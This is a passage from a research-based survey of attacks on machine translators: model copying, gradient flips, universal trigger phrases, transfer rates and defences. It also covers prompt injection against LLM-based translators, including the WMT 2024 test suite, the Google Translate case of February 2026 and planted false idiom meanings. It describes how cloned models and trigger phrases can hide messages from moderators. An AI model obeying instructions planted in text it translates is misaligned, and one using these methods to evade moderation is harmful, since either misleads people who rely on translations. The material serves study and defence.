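In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022), Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues measured added toxicity from both causes. They used a model from No Language Left Behind to translate 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages. The sentences followed templates such as "I am a disabled parent", with hundreds of descriptions of people in place of "disabled". A program flagged any translation that contained a word from a list of offensive terms.

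On average it flagged 0.36% of translations. Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin were above 2%. No language exceeded 5%, but only because the researchers had excluded those that did, believing that their word lists were faulty. Native speakers checked every flagged translation in eight languages, including these seven:

| Language | Flagged | Confirmed as offensive | Share of all sentences |
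|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 4,951 | 1.05% |
| Basque | 4,802 | 4,757 | 1.01% |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 1,827 | 0.39% |
| French | 898 | 897 | 0.19% |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 765 | 0.16% |
| Catalan | 158 | 158 | 0.03% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 49 | 20 | 0.004% |

These rates don't apply to ordinary text, because the researchers chose sentences about identity that are likely to cause trouble. When the same model translated a standard set of more formal sentences, the checkers confirmed only five offensive items across all eight languages.

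Some of the descriptions were words such as "blicket", "coodle" and "tulver", which psychologists invented for experiments with children. The program flagged 3.0% of the translations in this group, about eight times the average and more than in any other group. This is the closest thing to a large-scale measurement of how often harmless nonsense is translated into abuse. But the group also included real words such as "tannin", and some of the other words have slang meanings. One of the worst was "doff", which the researchers think the model may have confused with "dof", South African slang for stupid.

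It is unclear how much of this was hallucination. Costa-jussà and colleagues considered a word more likely to be hallucinated if the source sentence contributed less than 40% to its prediction. Among words that translated the descriptions, 54% of the offensive ones fell below this threshold, compared with 45% of the others. The difference is small, and the threshold is crude because the average contribution for all words was 39%. Plain mistranslation probably caused much of the problem.

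### Removing the abuse

Developers can remove the mismatched pairs before training. Costa-jussà and colleagues trained separate models for eight language pairs on four versions of the data and counted the offensive output. The table covers four of the pairs and leaves out the harshest version, which dropped every sentence pair containing any offensive term:

| English to | No filter | Pairs removed if the sides differed by more than one offensive term | Pairs removed if they differed at all |
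|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 1,167 | 1,373 | 129 |
| Kinyarwanda | 3,697 | 3,029 | 70 |
| Spanish | 2,320 | 1,171 | 247 |
| Western Persian | 700 | 844 | 80 |

The strict filter removed about 90% or more of the offensive output with little effect on translation quality. The lenient one removed much less and sometimes made the problem worse. This may explain the weak results in No Language Left Behind, which also removed only pairs that differed by several offensive terms. With its filters, offensive items fell from 33 to 22 for Samoan and only from 138 to 136 for Twi, and rose from 14 to 22 for Venetian.

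The same word lists were used to choose which pairs to remove and to count the offensive output, so insults missing from the lists could have stayed in the data and gone uncounted afterwards. Developers also can't simply remove all offensive language, because a translator trained without insults can't translate them faithfully.

Other methods correct the translation as the model produces it, without changing the model. *ReSeTOX* (2023) describes a system that checks the output for added toxicity. If it finds any, it uses one gradient step to adjust the numbers from which the decoder calculates its attention, balancing lower toxicity against translation quality. This reduced added toxicity by 57% and kept 99.5% of the quality. Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues used a different method in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (2023),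 which removed 25% to 95% of added toxicity, depending on the kind of text or speech. Meta used such techniques in the speech translators that *Seamless* (2023) describes.

Word lists are much less suited to catching threats. The lists in No Language Left Behind cover swear words, insults, sexual terms and hate speech, but "I will bomb the country" uses ordinary words that are needed every day to translate news. A filter using those lists would probably miss both this sentence and the prophecy about the end times.

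## From a copied model to Google, Bing and Systran

The gradient searches need a model's parameters, which commercial translation services keep secret. So in 2020 Wallace and colleagues ran the searches on imitation models of Google, Bing and Systran, then pasted the results into the real translators.

### Training the copy

The attacker collects ordinary sentences, translates them with the service, and trains a new translator on the resulting pairs as if people had written them. Developers do much the same when they distil a large model into a small one, but they usually know the large model's training data and can see the probability it gave to every word, while the attacker sees only the finished translation.

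Wallace and colleagues first copied a translator of their own, so that they could control how much the attacker knew. Their German-to-English model, trained on TED talks, had a BLEU score of 34.6. A copy with the same design, trained on the same German sentences, scored 34.4. Another copy, which used a different type of network and sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, still scored 33.8, although it needed three times as much text. With the same sentences, a copy learned faster from the machine's translations than the original had from human ones, probably because machine translations are simpler.

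A copy can translate as well as the original but make different mistakes, which would make it less useful to an attacker. The researchers therefore also scored the copies' output against the original's output instead of a human reference. Two Transformers trained on the same human translations, but with different random starting parameters, scored 62.1 against each other. The copies scored between 63.2 and 69.7 against the original, so even the lowest-scoring copy resembled it slightly more than the two Transformers resembled each other.

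For the commercial systems, Wallace and colleagues used about 4.5 million English sentences from a public collection and trained one large Transformer per service on the German translations. On news sentences, the copies were within 0.6 BLEU points of the originals:

| System | BLEU of the original | BLEU of the copy | Copy scored against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 65.6 |
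| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 67.7 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 69.0 |

The method also worked for Nepali to English, where translated text is scarce. Google scored 22.1 and its copy 22.0, while the best public system scored 15.1.

The copies also picked up mistakes. In one test sentence, "an extraordinarily banal boson" makes it possible to read the article. Systran and its copy both translated "boson" as "Sohn", the German for "son", while Google, Bing and their copies correctly wrote "Boson". Shared errors are useful to an attacker, who can find them by studying the copy.

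The data can be very cheap. The 4.5 million sentences contain about 641 million characters, which would have cost $12,803 to translate through Google's paid interface at 2020 prices. Microsoft sold a $6,000 monthly subscription that would have covered all of them. But both companies also had free translation web pages, and a program can paste sentences into those. At five seconds per sentence, the job takes 6,207 hours of computer time, which would cost about $10 on the cheapest rented machine, at $0.0016 an hour. One machine would need more than eight months, so an attacker who wanted the data sooner would have to rent more. This estimate excludes the cost of training the copy and depends on the service letting a stranger send millions of free requests.

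### How many attacks reached the real systems

The transfer rate is the share of attacks that succeed on the copy and also succeed on the original. Multiplying it by the success rate on the copy gives the share of all attempts that worked on the commercial system, which is the last column here:

| Attack and system | Worked on the copy | Tokens changed | Transfer rate | Worked on the real system |
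|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip, Google | 87.5% | 10.1% | 22.0% | 19% |
| Flip, Bing | 79.5% | 10.7% | 12.0% | 10% |
| Flip, Systran | 77.0% | 13.3% | 23.0% | 18% |
| Nonsense, Google | 88.0% | 34.3% | 17.5% | 15% |
| Nonsense, Bing | 90.5% | 29.2% | 14.5% | 13% |
| Nonsense, Systran | 91.0% | 37.4% | 11.0% | 10% |

Each row uses the same 200 news sentences, so about 38 flips worked on Google, 19 on Bing and 35 on Systran. With samples this small, chance could move a transfer rate by five or six percentage points in either direction. The difference between Google and Systran on flips is too small to mean anything, but Bing was probably harder to flip.

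Most attacks failed to transfer even though the copies were good. One likely reason is that a copy and its original often word the same translation differently. If the copy outputs "kalt" and Google outputs "kühl", an edit that turns "kalt" into "heiß" on the copy has no "kalt" to change in Google's translation. Transfer can also fail when an edit makes the wrong word only slightly more probable than the right one on the copy, because the wrong word may still be slightly less probable on the original.

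The 19% is much lower than the 22°C example suggests because of how the researchers chose their targets. In the antonym test, a program picked the word to flip at random from those with a listed antonym, and nobody looked for sentences that would be easy to attack or words that would be embarrassing to get wrong. Wallace and colleagues selected the sentences for the published examples by hand, and 100°F and 22°C are not antonyms. The examples prove that such failures existed in Google's translator, but the antonym test is a better guide to how often an attack on an arbitrary sentence worked.

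Even the antonym test may overstate the attacker's success, since some of the 19% may be correct translations of a changed sentence, the problem that Wu and colleagues measured. The nonsense figures come from altered news sentences, so they don't show how likely a disguised threat is to work.

A real attacker can test candidate sentences on Google before using them and discard any that fail. If each sentence has an independent 19% chance of working, an attacker who tries ten has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works. A low transfer rate is therefore much less reassuring for Google than it looks, at least where the attacker can pick the text.

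Wallace and colleagues also tested how much the copying helped. They attacked an ordinary Transformer trained on public human translations and sent the results to Google, where 8.8% of them worked. They describe this as about half the rate for the imitation model, which suggests that they were comparing it with the 17.5% for nonsense. Some attacks would therefore still have worked if the attacker had never sent Google any sentences to collect training data.

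### Phrases that work on any input

All of these attacks need a new search for each sentence. Wallace and colleagues also looked for phrases that an attacker could find once and then attach to anything. They began with seven random tokens at the end of the input and replaced them by the usual gradient method, except that they averaged the gradient over a batch of different sentences:

g = (1/n) Σ_i ∇L(x_i + t)

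Here x_i is one of the n sentences, t is the phrase, and the gradient is taken at the phrase's tokens. A replacement that helps with only one sentence has little effect on the average, so the search tends to select tokens that work on most of the sentences.

They used this for two opposite purposes. To wreck a translation, they chose the phrase that made the model's original output as unlikely as possible. The search ended with the German word "Siehe" ("see", as in "see also") repeated seven times. When they added this to the end of "I heard machine translation is now superhuman", Systran produced a German sentence about some manuscripts coming to the fore again this year. Across the 200 test sentences, Systran's translations with the phrase scored only 5.46 BLEU against its translations without it. They set up the score so that translating the extra words would not in itself lower it. When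 they added seven random tokens instead, the scores were 62.2 and 58.8, so the damage came from the particular phrase and not just from having junk at the end.

For the other purpose, they reversed the sign of the loss and searched for a phrase that kept the original translation as likely as possible, as if nothing had been added. The result was a string of German and English fragments beginning ", kostenfrei übrigens categories". Bing usually left both the phrase and everything after it out of the translation. A plausible explanation is that the phrase made the decoder end its output early.

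To test this, the researchers placed the phrase between a harmless opening, such as a sentence about tennis, and an ending that resembled a secret message, such as "i hid the gun" or "the revolution begins at 6pm". They used ten openings and ten endings. In 76 of the 100 combinations, Bing dropped the phrase and the ending or replaced them with punctuation. Someone who read only the German would see the harmless opening. This could matter wherever a moderator or a filter works from translations, although anyone who glanced at the English would notice the odd phrase.

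There is less evidence for these phrases than for the flips. Judging the results took manual work, so Wallace and colleagues measured each phrase on only one system. They say all three systems were susceptible to the different attacks, but give no rates for the other two. They also report no comparison with random phrases for Bing, so it's unclear how often Bing would have dropped text after a random one.

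### Attacks built on other translators

Researchers at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, tested transfer under stricter conditions in *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation using Paraphrase*. They used eight openly available systems, none a copy of another, that translate English into German, Czech or Chinese. For each of 1,418 news sentences, their program generated up to 1,000 paraphrases and picked the one that best combined a small change to the English with a large change to the translation.

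To pass their test, an attack had to score above 1 on the measure from Michel and colleagues, meaning it damaged the translation more than the source. The MITRE team measured both kinds of damage with the character-overlap score chrF, but found that they couldn't be compared directly because chrF gives much lower values for Chinese. One pair of texts about an Afghan election scored 0.61 in English but 0.13 in Chinese. An attack could exploit this difference without exposing any weakness in the translator, so the researchers converted all scores to an English equivalent.

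They also varied whether the attacker had a human translation of each sentence to aim at. A real attacker rarely would, and it made a large difference to transfer:

| System used to build the attack | Passed with human translations | Passed without them |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked system itself | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| One other system | 16 of 56 | 2 of 56 |
| All seven other systems together | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

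Without the conversion, the middle row would have read 31 and 9, so an uncorrected score can make attacks seem to transfer far better than they do. The researchers found no pattern in how vulnerable each system was to attacks built on the others. Attacks built on a multilingual model did not even transfer better between its target languages, although the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

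Some attacks caused striking errors in the system they were built for. Changing "a" to "most" in "Prince Harry detonated a recently detected mine in Angola" led a Facebook model to produce a German sentence meaning that Prince Harry had last detonated in Angola. A stray "'s" in a long sentence about The New York Times made a different model's translation describe the Times as an American actress.

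MITRE's 2 out of 56 can't be compared directly with the transfer rates of 2020 because the two studies counted different things. MITRE counted a pairing as a pass only if the attacks did more harm than good on average over the whole test set. For individual sentences, the damage outweighed the edit in 35% of the transferred attacks, compared with 66% when the researchers attacked the system they had built the attack on. The MITRE attacker also had no imitation model, so the closest figure from 2020 is 8.8%, not 22%. Both studies suggest that an unrelated translator is a poor substitute for the target when building an attack. The good results from combining seven systems suggest that an attacker who can't copy the target could use several translators instead, though the average scores were so close to 1 that the passes were narrow.

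Other researchers report more success against commercial services, but by looser standards. In *TransFool* (2023), which measured success by loss of quality, an attack on Google's English-to-French translator succeeded 67.8% of the time, compared with 23.5% for Seq2Sick. *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023) describes its attacks as moderately transferable between open translators. The attacks that did the most damage on the first system transferred best.

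Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, went after Google, Alibaba and Baidu with very few queries. Their method was designed for text classifiers, and they treat a translation as a label from an endless list. They collect a victim's outputs for 50 texts and sort the texts and outputs into three clusters of similar meaning. Then they train a small classifier to predict the cluster. This is a much cruder stand-in than an imitation model, since it can't translate anything. To attack a sentence, they find the cluster furthest from it in meaning, work out which words hold the sentence back from that cluster, and replace those words with synonyms. They send the translator only one to five finished candidates. With five, BLEU fell by these shares of its original value:

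| Service | English to French | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 27% | 47% |
| Alibaba | 49% | 64% |
| Baidu | 46% | 60% |

These losses are large, but they probably overstate the harm. If the attack replaces "hate" with "abhor", a good translator may choose a different French verb, and the BLEU score will fall because the translation no longer matches the reference. Neither this attack nor the direct search by Chertkov and colleagues, which the 2025 study used for comparison, controls what the new translation contains. The direct search did more damage on Baidu's Chinese, with a loss of 68%, but it needed about 46 queries per sentence and strayed much further from the original meaning.

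Neither result shows how often an outsider could make these services output a chosen wrong word. The 2020 antonym test is still the most direct measurement of that.

### Misleading the copier

If copying a model makes attacks easier, a translation service could try to make the copy worse. Wallace and colleagues designed a defence that sometimes returns a slightly different translation, chosen to mislead the training of a copied model.

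When someone trains a copy on a translation, the gradient determines which way the copy's parameters move. The defender therefore generates 100 alternatives to the best translation y, discards those that differ too much from it, and looks among the rest for

ỹ = argmin_y′ cos(∇L(x, y), ∇L(x, y′))

The lower the cosine, the more the chosen translation should misdirect the copy's training. The defender can't see the copier's parameters, so it estimates the gradients using ten saved versions of its own Transformer. For a German sentence meaning that other places in the country had similar rooms, the candidates included "other sites in the country had similar rooms", which keeps the meaning, and "another place in the country had similar rooms", which turns several places into one.

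The researchers tried this on their TED-talk translator, using malicious nonsense as the attack. A lower threshold lets the defender return translations that differ more from the best one:

| Required BLEU match with the best translation | Copy scored against the original | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69.7 | 38.0% |
| 90 | 63.9 | 32.5% |
| 80 | 57.8 | 29.5% |
| 70 | 53.5 | 27.0% |

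The 38% transfer rate is higher than any rate on the commercial systems, probably because this copy had the same design as its original and learned from the same source sentences. No defence of this kind could bring the rate to zero, because separately trained models share some weaknesses even without copying. When Wallace and colleagues trained two Transformers on different halves of the TED data, 11.5% of attacks transferred from one to the other. If that is a rough floor, copying accounted for 26.5 of the 38 percentage points, and the defence's strongest setting removed 11 of those, or about 40%.

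The defence makes translations worse for honest users. In one setting, it lowered the service's own BLEU score from 34.6 to 33.8 and the copy's from 34.5 to 32.7. The service also has to produce 100 translations of every sentence and calculate a gradient for each, which would be a heavy computing load at Google's scale. The experiment did not test a copier who knew about the defence and tried to get around it.

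Limiting the number of free requests is simpler. Many public translation pages had no such limit in 2020, which made the $10 estimate possible. By the time of *TransFool*, Google had a daily limit, which stopped the researchers from testing one attack that needed many queries. Wallace and colleagues expect limits to slow copying but not prevent it. A service can also watch for unusual patterns of requests, at the risk of blocking legitimate customers. Or it can plant errors in a few translations so that it can later recognise a stolen model. These errors help to prove a theft, but a thief may be able to remove them by training the model further.

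### Do the attacks still work?

Wallace and colleagues reported the weaknesses to all three companies and gave them the proposed defence. The services have changed a great deal since 2020. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, has an entry on the attacks but mentions no later test. A limited literature search in December 2026 found no rerun of the flips, the nonsense or the universal phrases on current versions of Google, Bing or Systran. A fair rerun would need newly trained copies, because a model trained on Google's 2020 output imitates the old translator.

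Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent experiment, described in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*. Their aim was to create harder test sentences, not attacks. They took their gradients from a model that predicts how difficult an English text is to translate. Because that model uses only the English text, they didn't need access to any translator or a copy of one. They rewrote 200 texts and had three systems translate them into five languages. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the average score fell by 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's language models, and by 0.13 for an older open translator.

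The rewritten texts did not have to keep the original meaning. "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." Raters gave the grammar of a sample of the new texts 2.4 out of 5, against 4.0 for the originals, so some of the loss may reflect worse English. The experiment suggests that text built with gradients can still cause problems for a recent model, but Kalikman and colleagues did not try to put a particular word into the translation.

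## Translators built on large language models

Wallace and colleagues attacked translators that had been trained only to translate. Several large translation services now also use large language models, which learn first to predict the next token in huge amounts of general text and then to follow instructions.

Google added its Gemini models to text translation in Search and the Translate app on 12 December 2025. The announcement, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* (Yao, 2025), gives the idiom "stole my thunder" as an example. The new Spanish translation replaces the thunder with a phrase meaning that someone took all the limelight. The change began in the United States and India, for translation between English and nearly 20 languages. Google Translate supports almost 250 languages, according to *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao,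 2026).

Dedicated translators remain in use alongside the new models. Engadget's *Google Translate now offers Gemini-assisted translations* describes a version of the app that offers "Fast" and "Advanced" options, where only the description of "Advanced" mentions Gemini. Google Cloud sells businesses a Gemini-based language model fine-tuned for translation, but its default is still a dedicated translator. Microsoft also defaults to a dedicated translator and offers models such as GPT-5.4 as an option. DeepL has built its own language model for translation and lets paying customers switch back to its "classic" model. OpenAI opened a separate translation page in January 2026 with 25 languages, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI quietly launches ChatGPT Translate with support for 25 languages* (2026). Two people using the same company's translator may therefore be using different kinds of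 model, which makes attacks on these services harder to study.

### Instructions and source in one text

A dedicated translator receives the source sentence through its encoder, which has no separate place for instructions. Most language models have only a decoder. The service writes a prompt, such as a request to translate the following text from English into German, and puts the user's sentence after it. The model then continues the text. For each new word y, the two kinds of system calculate

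dedicated translator: P(y | s, g)

language model: P(y | i, s, g)

The language model receives the instruction i, the source s and the translation so far g as a single sequence of tokens. The service can put labels or markers between them, but these are tokens too, and the model has to learn what they mean.

This design makes the translator more flexible. Microsoft lets customers ask its language models for a formal or informal tone and supply up to five example translations to imitate. But the translations take longer and vary more, according to Doss (2025), who announced the feature for Microsoft. Both language models and dedicated translators can also add words that have no basis in the source, though Microsoft describes this as a risk only of language models.

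### Typing errors do less damage

Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, compared four kinds of translator on text with typing errors. OPUS is a set of small dedicated models, each for one language pair. NLLB is the large dedicated model from No Language Left Behind. Tower is an open language model trained to translate, and GPT-3.5 is an older general model from OpenAI. The researchers put errors into 10% to 100% of the words in a standard test set and scored the results with COMET, a neural network that compares a translation with the source and a human reference. They then fitted a straight line to the scores to estimate how many points each system would lose if every word contained an error. For English to French, they found:

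| Translator | Parameters | COMET on clean text | Points lost, letters swapped | Points lost, neighbouring key hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 233 million | 87.7 | 71.0 | 73.4 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 88.1 | 21.8 | 25.1 |
| Tower | 7 billion | 88.8 | 18.7 | 27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | not published | 88.8 | 4.5 | 8.2 |

The four translators are about equally good on clean text. When one word in ten has swapped letters, the fitted lines show a loss of about 7 points for OPUS and less than half a point for GPT-3.5. This is a large change from 2017, when Belinkov and Bisk found that swapped letters ruined the output of a leading translator. GPT-3.5 did much worse from Korean into English, where swaps lowered its score by 20.9 points.

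Using a language model doesn't fully explain the improvement, since NLLB, a dedicated translator, handled swapped letters better than Tower when translating into English. Size and the number of languages don't explain it either. A version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters was about as robust as the larger one, while M2M-100, which is also multilingual and has 1.2 billion parameters, degraded nearly as much as OPUS. Peters and Martins don't know the cause. None of the open models used a technique designed to improve robustness.

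A stronger translator's mistakes can also be harder to notice. As the researchers swapped more letters in French sentences, NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English, so a reader would have had little warning when the meaning was wrong.

Newer models still lose some accuracy when their input contains typing errors. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, on tasks including translation, reading comprehension and mathematics. A program added errors like those people make, such as hitting a neighbouring key or swapping two letters typed with different hands. With one error for every ten words, average performance across all tasks fell by 9.9% for the smallest Gemma model and 3.7% for the largest. The Qwen models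 showed no such benefit from size. The Gemma models were more robust when translating from English than into it.

Zhao and colleagues compared the effects of different sources of errors on a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. Its translation score fell from 35.4 to 29.7 as the rate of simulated typing errors rose from 10% to 70%. When the errors ignored the keyboard layout, it fell from 35.5 to 24.2. The researchers suggest that models have seen many ordinary typing errors in training, which would give an attacker a reason to choose unusual ones. But mistakes from Wikipedia's edit history did the most damage, lowering the score to 22.5 at the highest rate. Some of those edits replaced one word with another, so they could change the meaning as well as the spelling.

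Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop students from pasting exam questions into chatbots. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, they report an extreme test in which they put invisible characters after every character, so that "the" became six tokens. They tested mathematics and programming problems but not translation. With one invisible character after each visible one, Qwen3-30B's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.6% to 57.5%, and with three it fell to 2.2%. With the same insertions, DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 88.5% and then to 70.6%.

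Telling Qwen3-30B to remove the stray characters raised its accuracy in the milder test from 43.4% to 66.0% when it answered without its reasoning mode. Adding an example of a cleaned-up problem raised it to 78.8%. A translation service could put similar instructions in its prompt, which isn't possible with an ordinary dedicated translator.

The ability to read noisy text may be a disadvantage against malicious nonsense, since a model that can understand a mathematics problem through so much noise may also read "tobobombier" as a threat. None of the three studies tested this.

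### Random errors and chosen edits

These results don't show how well the new translators resist a targeted flip. The studies measure the average effect of random errors, whereas an attacker needs only one edit that works.

A 20-token sentence has about 655,000 one-token variants. Suppose one in 100 of them makes an old translator change "sad" to "happy", but only one in 100,000 does so with a new translator. A tester who tries 500 random variants should see about five flips on the old system and will almost certainly see none on the new one. But six or seven variants would still cause the flip on the new system, and an attacker with access to its gradients could use them to guide the search instead of trying variants at random.

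As with BLEU, one reversed word would barely change a COMET score averaged over a whole test set. The choice of errors also limits the test, because most swapped letters produce a misspelling, whereas the 2020 attacks could replace whole words. Zhao and colleagues deliberately left numbers free of errors, so their test contains nothing like the change from 100°F to 102°F.

Greater robustness probably makes some flips harder, because an edit is less likely to change which word the model picks when two words score almost equally. The size of this effect is unknown, because measuring it would require searching for the worst edits on the new models.

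### When the translator follows the text

Language models also allow an attack that needs no gradients, called prompt injection. The source text contains an instruction, and the model may follow it instead of translating it.

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, tested translation systems with general-knowledge questions, each preceded by a phrase telling the system to answer the question instead of translating it. A correct translation of a question is still a question, so a program can check the output for a question mark at the end. Language models often answered the questions, especially when the source was English, while dedicated translation systems did so less often. Under certain conditions, larger models were more susceptible than smaller ones, possibly because they are better at following instructions, including those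 they should translate.

The same researchers then ran a bigger test at WMT 2024, the main annual competition for translation systems. *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024) covered every language pair in the competition's general task. Besides the plain questions and the direct order to answer, it used four attacks meant to make the translation job look finished. In the first, the source text contains a short sentence with its translation, followed by a new instruction and a question. The second adds an example question with its answer, and the other two put the same material into JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data.

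The researchers used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each output was a translation, an answer or something else. The table compares its verdicts with the question-mark check:

| Type of system | Judged an answer, no attack | Judged an answer, direct order | No final question mark, direct order | Judged an answer, fake translation | No final question mark, fake translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
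| General language models | 6% | 46% | 38% | 39% | 16% |
| Language models tuned to translate | 6% | 26% | 5% | 31% | 8% |
| Online services | 7% | 14% | 6% | 32% | 8% |
| Other systems | 6% | 22% | 28% | 30% | 41% |

The direct order clearly worked on the general models, since both measures show a large effect on this group, which included GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1. For the tuned models and the online services, the two measures differ. An answer seldom ends in a question mark, so the judge probably mistook many translations for answers, and the true rates may be well below a third. The last row is the hardest to interpret because many of those systems translated badly even without an attack, and 22% of their ordinary outputs had no final question mark.

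The JSON versions produced fewer answers but more outputs that were neither answers nor translations. When the attack included an example in JSON, the judge classed only 47% of the general models' outputs as translations and 22% as answers, leaving almost a third as neither.

Miceli-Barone and Sun also found that systems with better ordinary translations tended to resist the attacks better. The relationship was weak, with translation quality accounting for only about 14% of the variation between systems. Translation quality also differs from model size, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding about larger models.

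For Czech to Ukrainian and Japanese to Chinese, the researchers wrote the attacks in both the source language and English, with unexpected results. General models answered the direct order 23 percentage points less often when it was in English. The online services did worse with English in most of the other attacks, mainly because they more often gave output in the wrong language. A service set to translate from Japanese may leave English text unchanged, which would be a failure to translate rather than a case of following the attack's instructions.

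In the 2024 test, the online services were the most robust group overall, but they were anonymous, and some may have been dedicated translators at the time. A service that has since switched to a language model could have become easier to attack even as its translations improved.

Prompt injection could in principle achieve the same result as a targeted flip. If a translator obeys instructions in the source text, an attacker can tell it to use a particular wrong word, without calculating a loss or copying the system. Anyone who can read the source language would see the instruction, but people who rely on a translation often can't read that language. The two studies tested only whether systems would answer questions, so they don't show how often such an instruction would succeed.

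### Google Translate in February 2026

In early 2026 a Tumblr user called Argumate noticed that Google Translate sometimes answered a question instead of only translating it. The post *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* repeated and extended the tests on 7 February. The tests put a question in another language, such as Chinese, above an English instruction to include an answer in the translation. Google Translate then sometimes output a translation of the question followed by an answer.

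On one question, this happened in about half of the attempts. It worked from Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and French into English, but not from English into other languages. It also failed if the instruction was in French, German or Japanese, or if there was no line break. Rewording the English instruction usually stopped it too. The post suggests that the successful wording may happen to resemble instructions from the model's training, but this is a guess.

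Several readers couldn't reproduce the result. One got it only after switching on automatic language detection, and another got it on a desktop computer but not when the browser identified itself as mobile. The most likely explanation is that Google was serving different models to different users. Google had added Gemini to Translate only two months earlier, starting in the United States and India, and the person who ran the February tests had connected through Chicago. One commenter reported that the website offered an "Advanced" setting built with Gemini.

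When asked what it was, the system answered that it was a large language model trained by Google. This is weak evidence by itself, because language models also produce false statements about themselves. In other answers, the system described a hair colour with an unfilled placeholder or said it worked as a teacher. But it also answered arithmetic questions in brackets, which a dedicated translator would be very unlikely to do, and Google had already announced the move to Gemini.

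The post is therefore good evidence that some users of Google Translate could trigger prompt injection in February 2026. It can't show how common the problem was or whether it still exists. Its tests covered only typed text. Translated web pages would be a more serious target, since a page's owner could hide an instruction that affects every visitor who translates the page.

### Misleading background information

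A prompt can also contain background information that the service has looked up, which gives an attacker another way to manipulate the translation. In *Exposing the Cracks*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) studied systems that look up the meaning of an idiom before translating it. The Finnish phrase "kankkulan kaivoon", for example, literally means "to Kankkula's well" but is used like the English "down the drain". The researchers gave the model the right meaning, no meaning, or a wrong one such as "to good use".

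They did this for ten language pairs, with 200 sentences each. GPT-4o mini rated how faithfully each translation conveyed the idiom, from 0 to 3, and its ratings agreed well with those of human linguists on a sample. The averages were:

| Model | No meaning supplied | Correct meaning | Opposite meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 1.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
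| Qwen3, 8 billion, without reasoning | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, with reasoning | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

False information made the translations worse than no information. Reasoning didn't help the model reject it. The final translation followed the false meaning even though the written reasoning often contradicted it. In a further test, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had higher confidence in its translation of the idiom when the supplied meaning was wrong.

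Sun and colleagues tried to correct this by training the same model on examples that paired a false meaning with a correct translation. For French to English, the model's rating rose from 0.7 to 1.8 when it was given the opposite meaning, but fell from 2.5 to 2.2 when it was given the correct one. Some of the gain came from the extra training on idioms, since training without false meanings also raised the rating with the opposite meaning, from 0.7 to 1.1. The model had learned to rely less on the supplied meaning, whether it was right or wrong.

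Of the recent work on language models, this comes closest to a targeted flip, because the false information can reverse the meaning of one chosen phrase. The source sentence stays the same, but the attacker has to change what the system looks up, for example by editing a page that it retrieves. In the experiment, the researchers put the false meanings into the prompt themselves, so the results don't show how easily an outsider could plant them.

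### Natural text that is hard to translate

Other researchers generate difficult text because current systems do so well on the usual tests. Kalikman and colleagues used a gradient method to lower average translation quality from 0.93 to 0.82. They achieved much of that drop without gradients by simply asking a language model for difficult text, which lowered the score to 0.86.

Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a language model to do the rewriting. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several versions of a text and learns to prefer those with the highest reward. The main part of the reward is

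r = 5 × (Q(x) − Q(y)), limited to between −2 and 2

where Q(x) is the estimated translation quality of the original text and Q(y) that of the rewritten one. If the rewrite lowers the quality from 0.63 to 0.48, the reward is 0.75. Smaller rewards encourage correct grammar, a similar length and a broadly similar meaning.

Those two quality scores are the averages the researchers measured before and after rewriting the WMT 2025 test set. Without the special training, the same model's rewrites scored 0.64, so just asking it for difficult text had no effect here. The trained model's rewrites had fewer grammatical errors than the originals. However, the translators in these tests were NLLB and a small dedicated system, so the results don't show that the text would be hard for Gemini or another strong language model to translate.

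Training for too long made the rewrites useless, because the model began to repeat phrases that earned high rewards. In one late version, the word pair "high high" occurred 1,965 times. The best version used more informal expressions such as "low key" and "dead set", which the translators may have handled poorly.

Neither method gives much direct help to an attacker who wants to change "sad" to "happy". Both reward any drop in quality, no matter which words are mistranslated, and both may rewrite most of the source.

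## Why these failures are hard to rule out

Developers can also use gradients to attack a translation model during its training, then train it on the attacked sentences paired with the correct translations. This method, called adversarial training, protects well against the kinds of attack used in training but much less well against others, so developers still need ways to find the remaining failures.

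### Training on attacked sentences

Ebrahimi and colleagues tried this on their letter-by-letter translators in 2018. For each batch of training sentences, their program used the gradient to find a damaging edit for every word, then made all the edits at once. The model trained on both the clean and the edited sentences, which took about three times as long as normal training. These are the BLEU scores for German to English:

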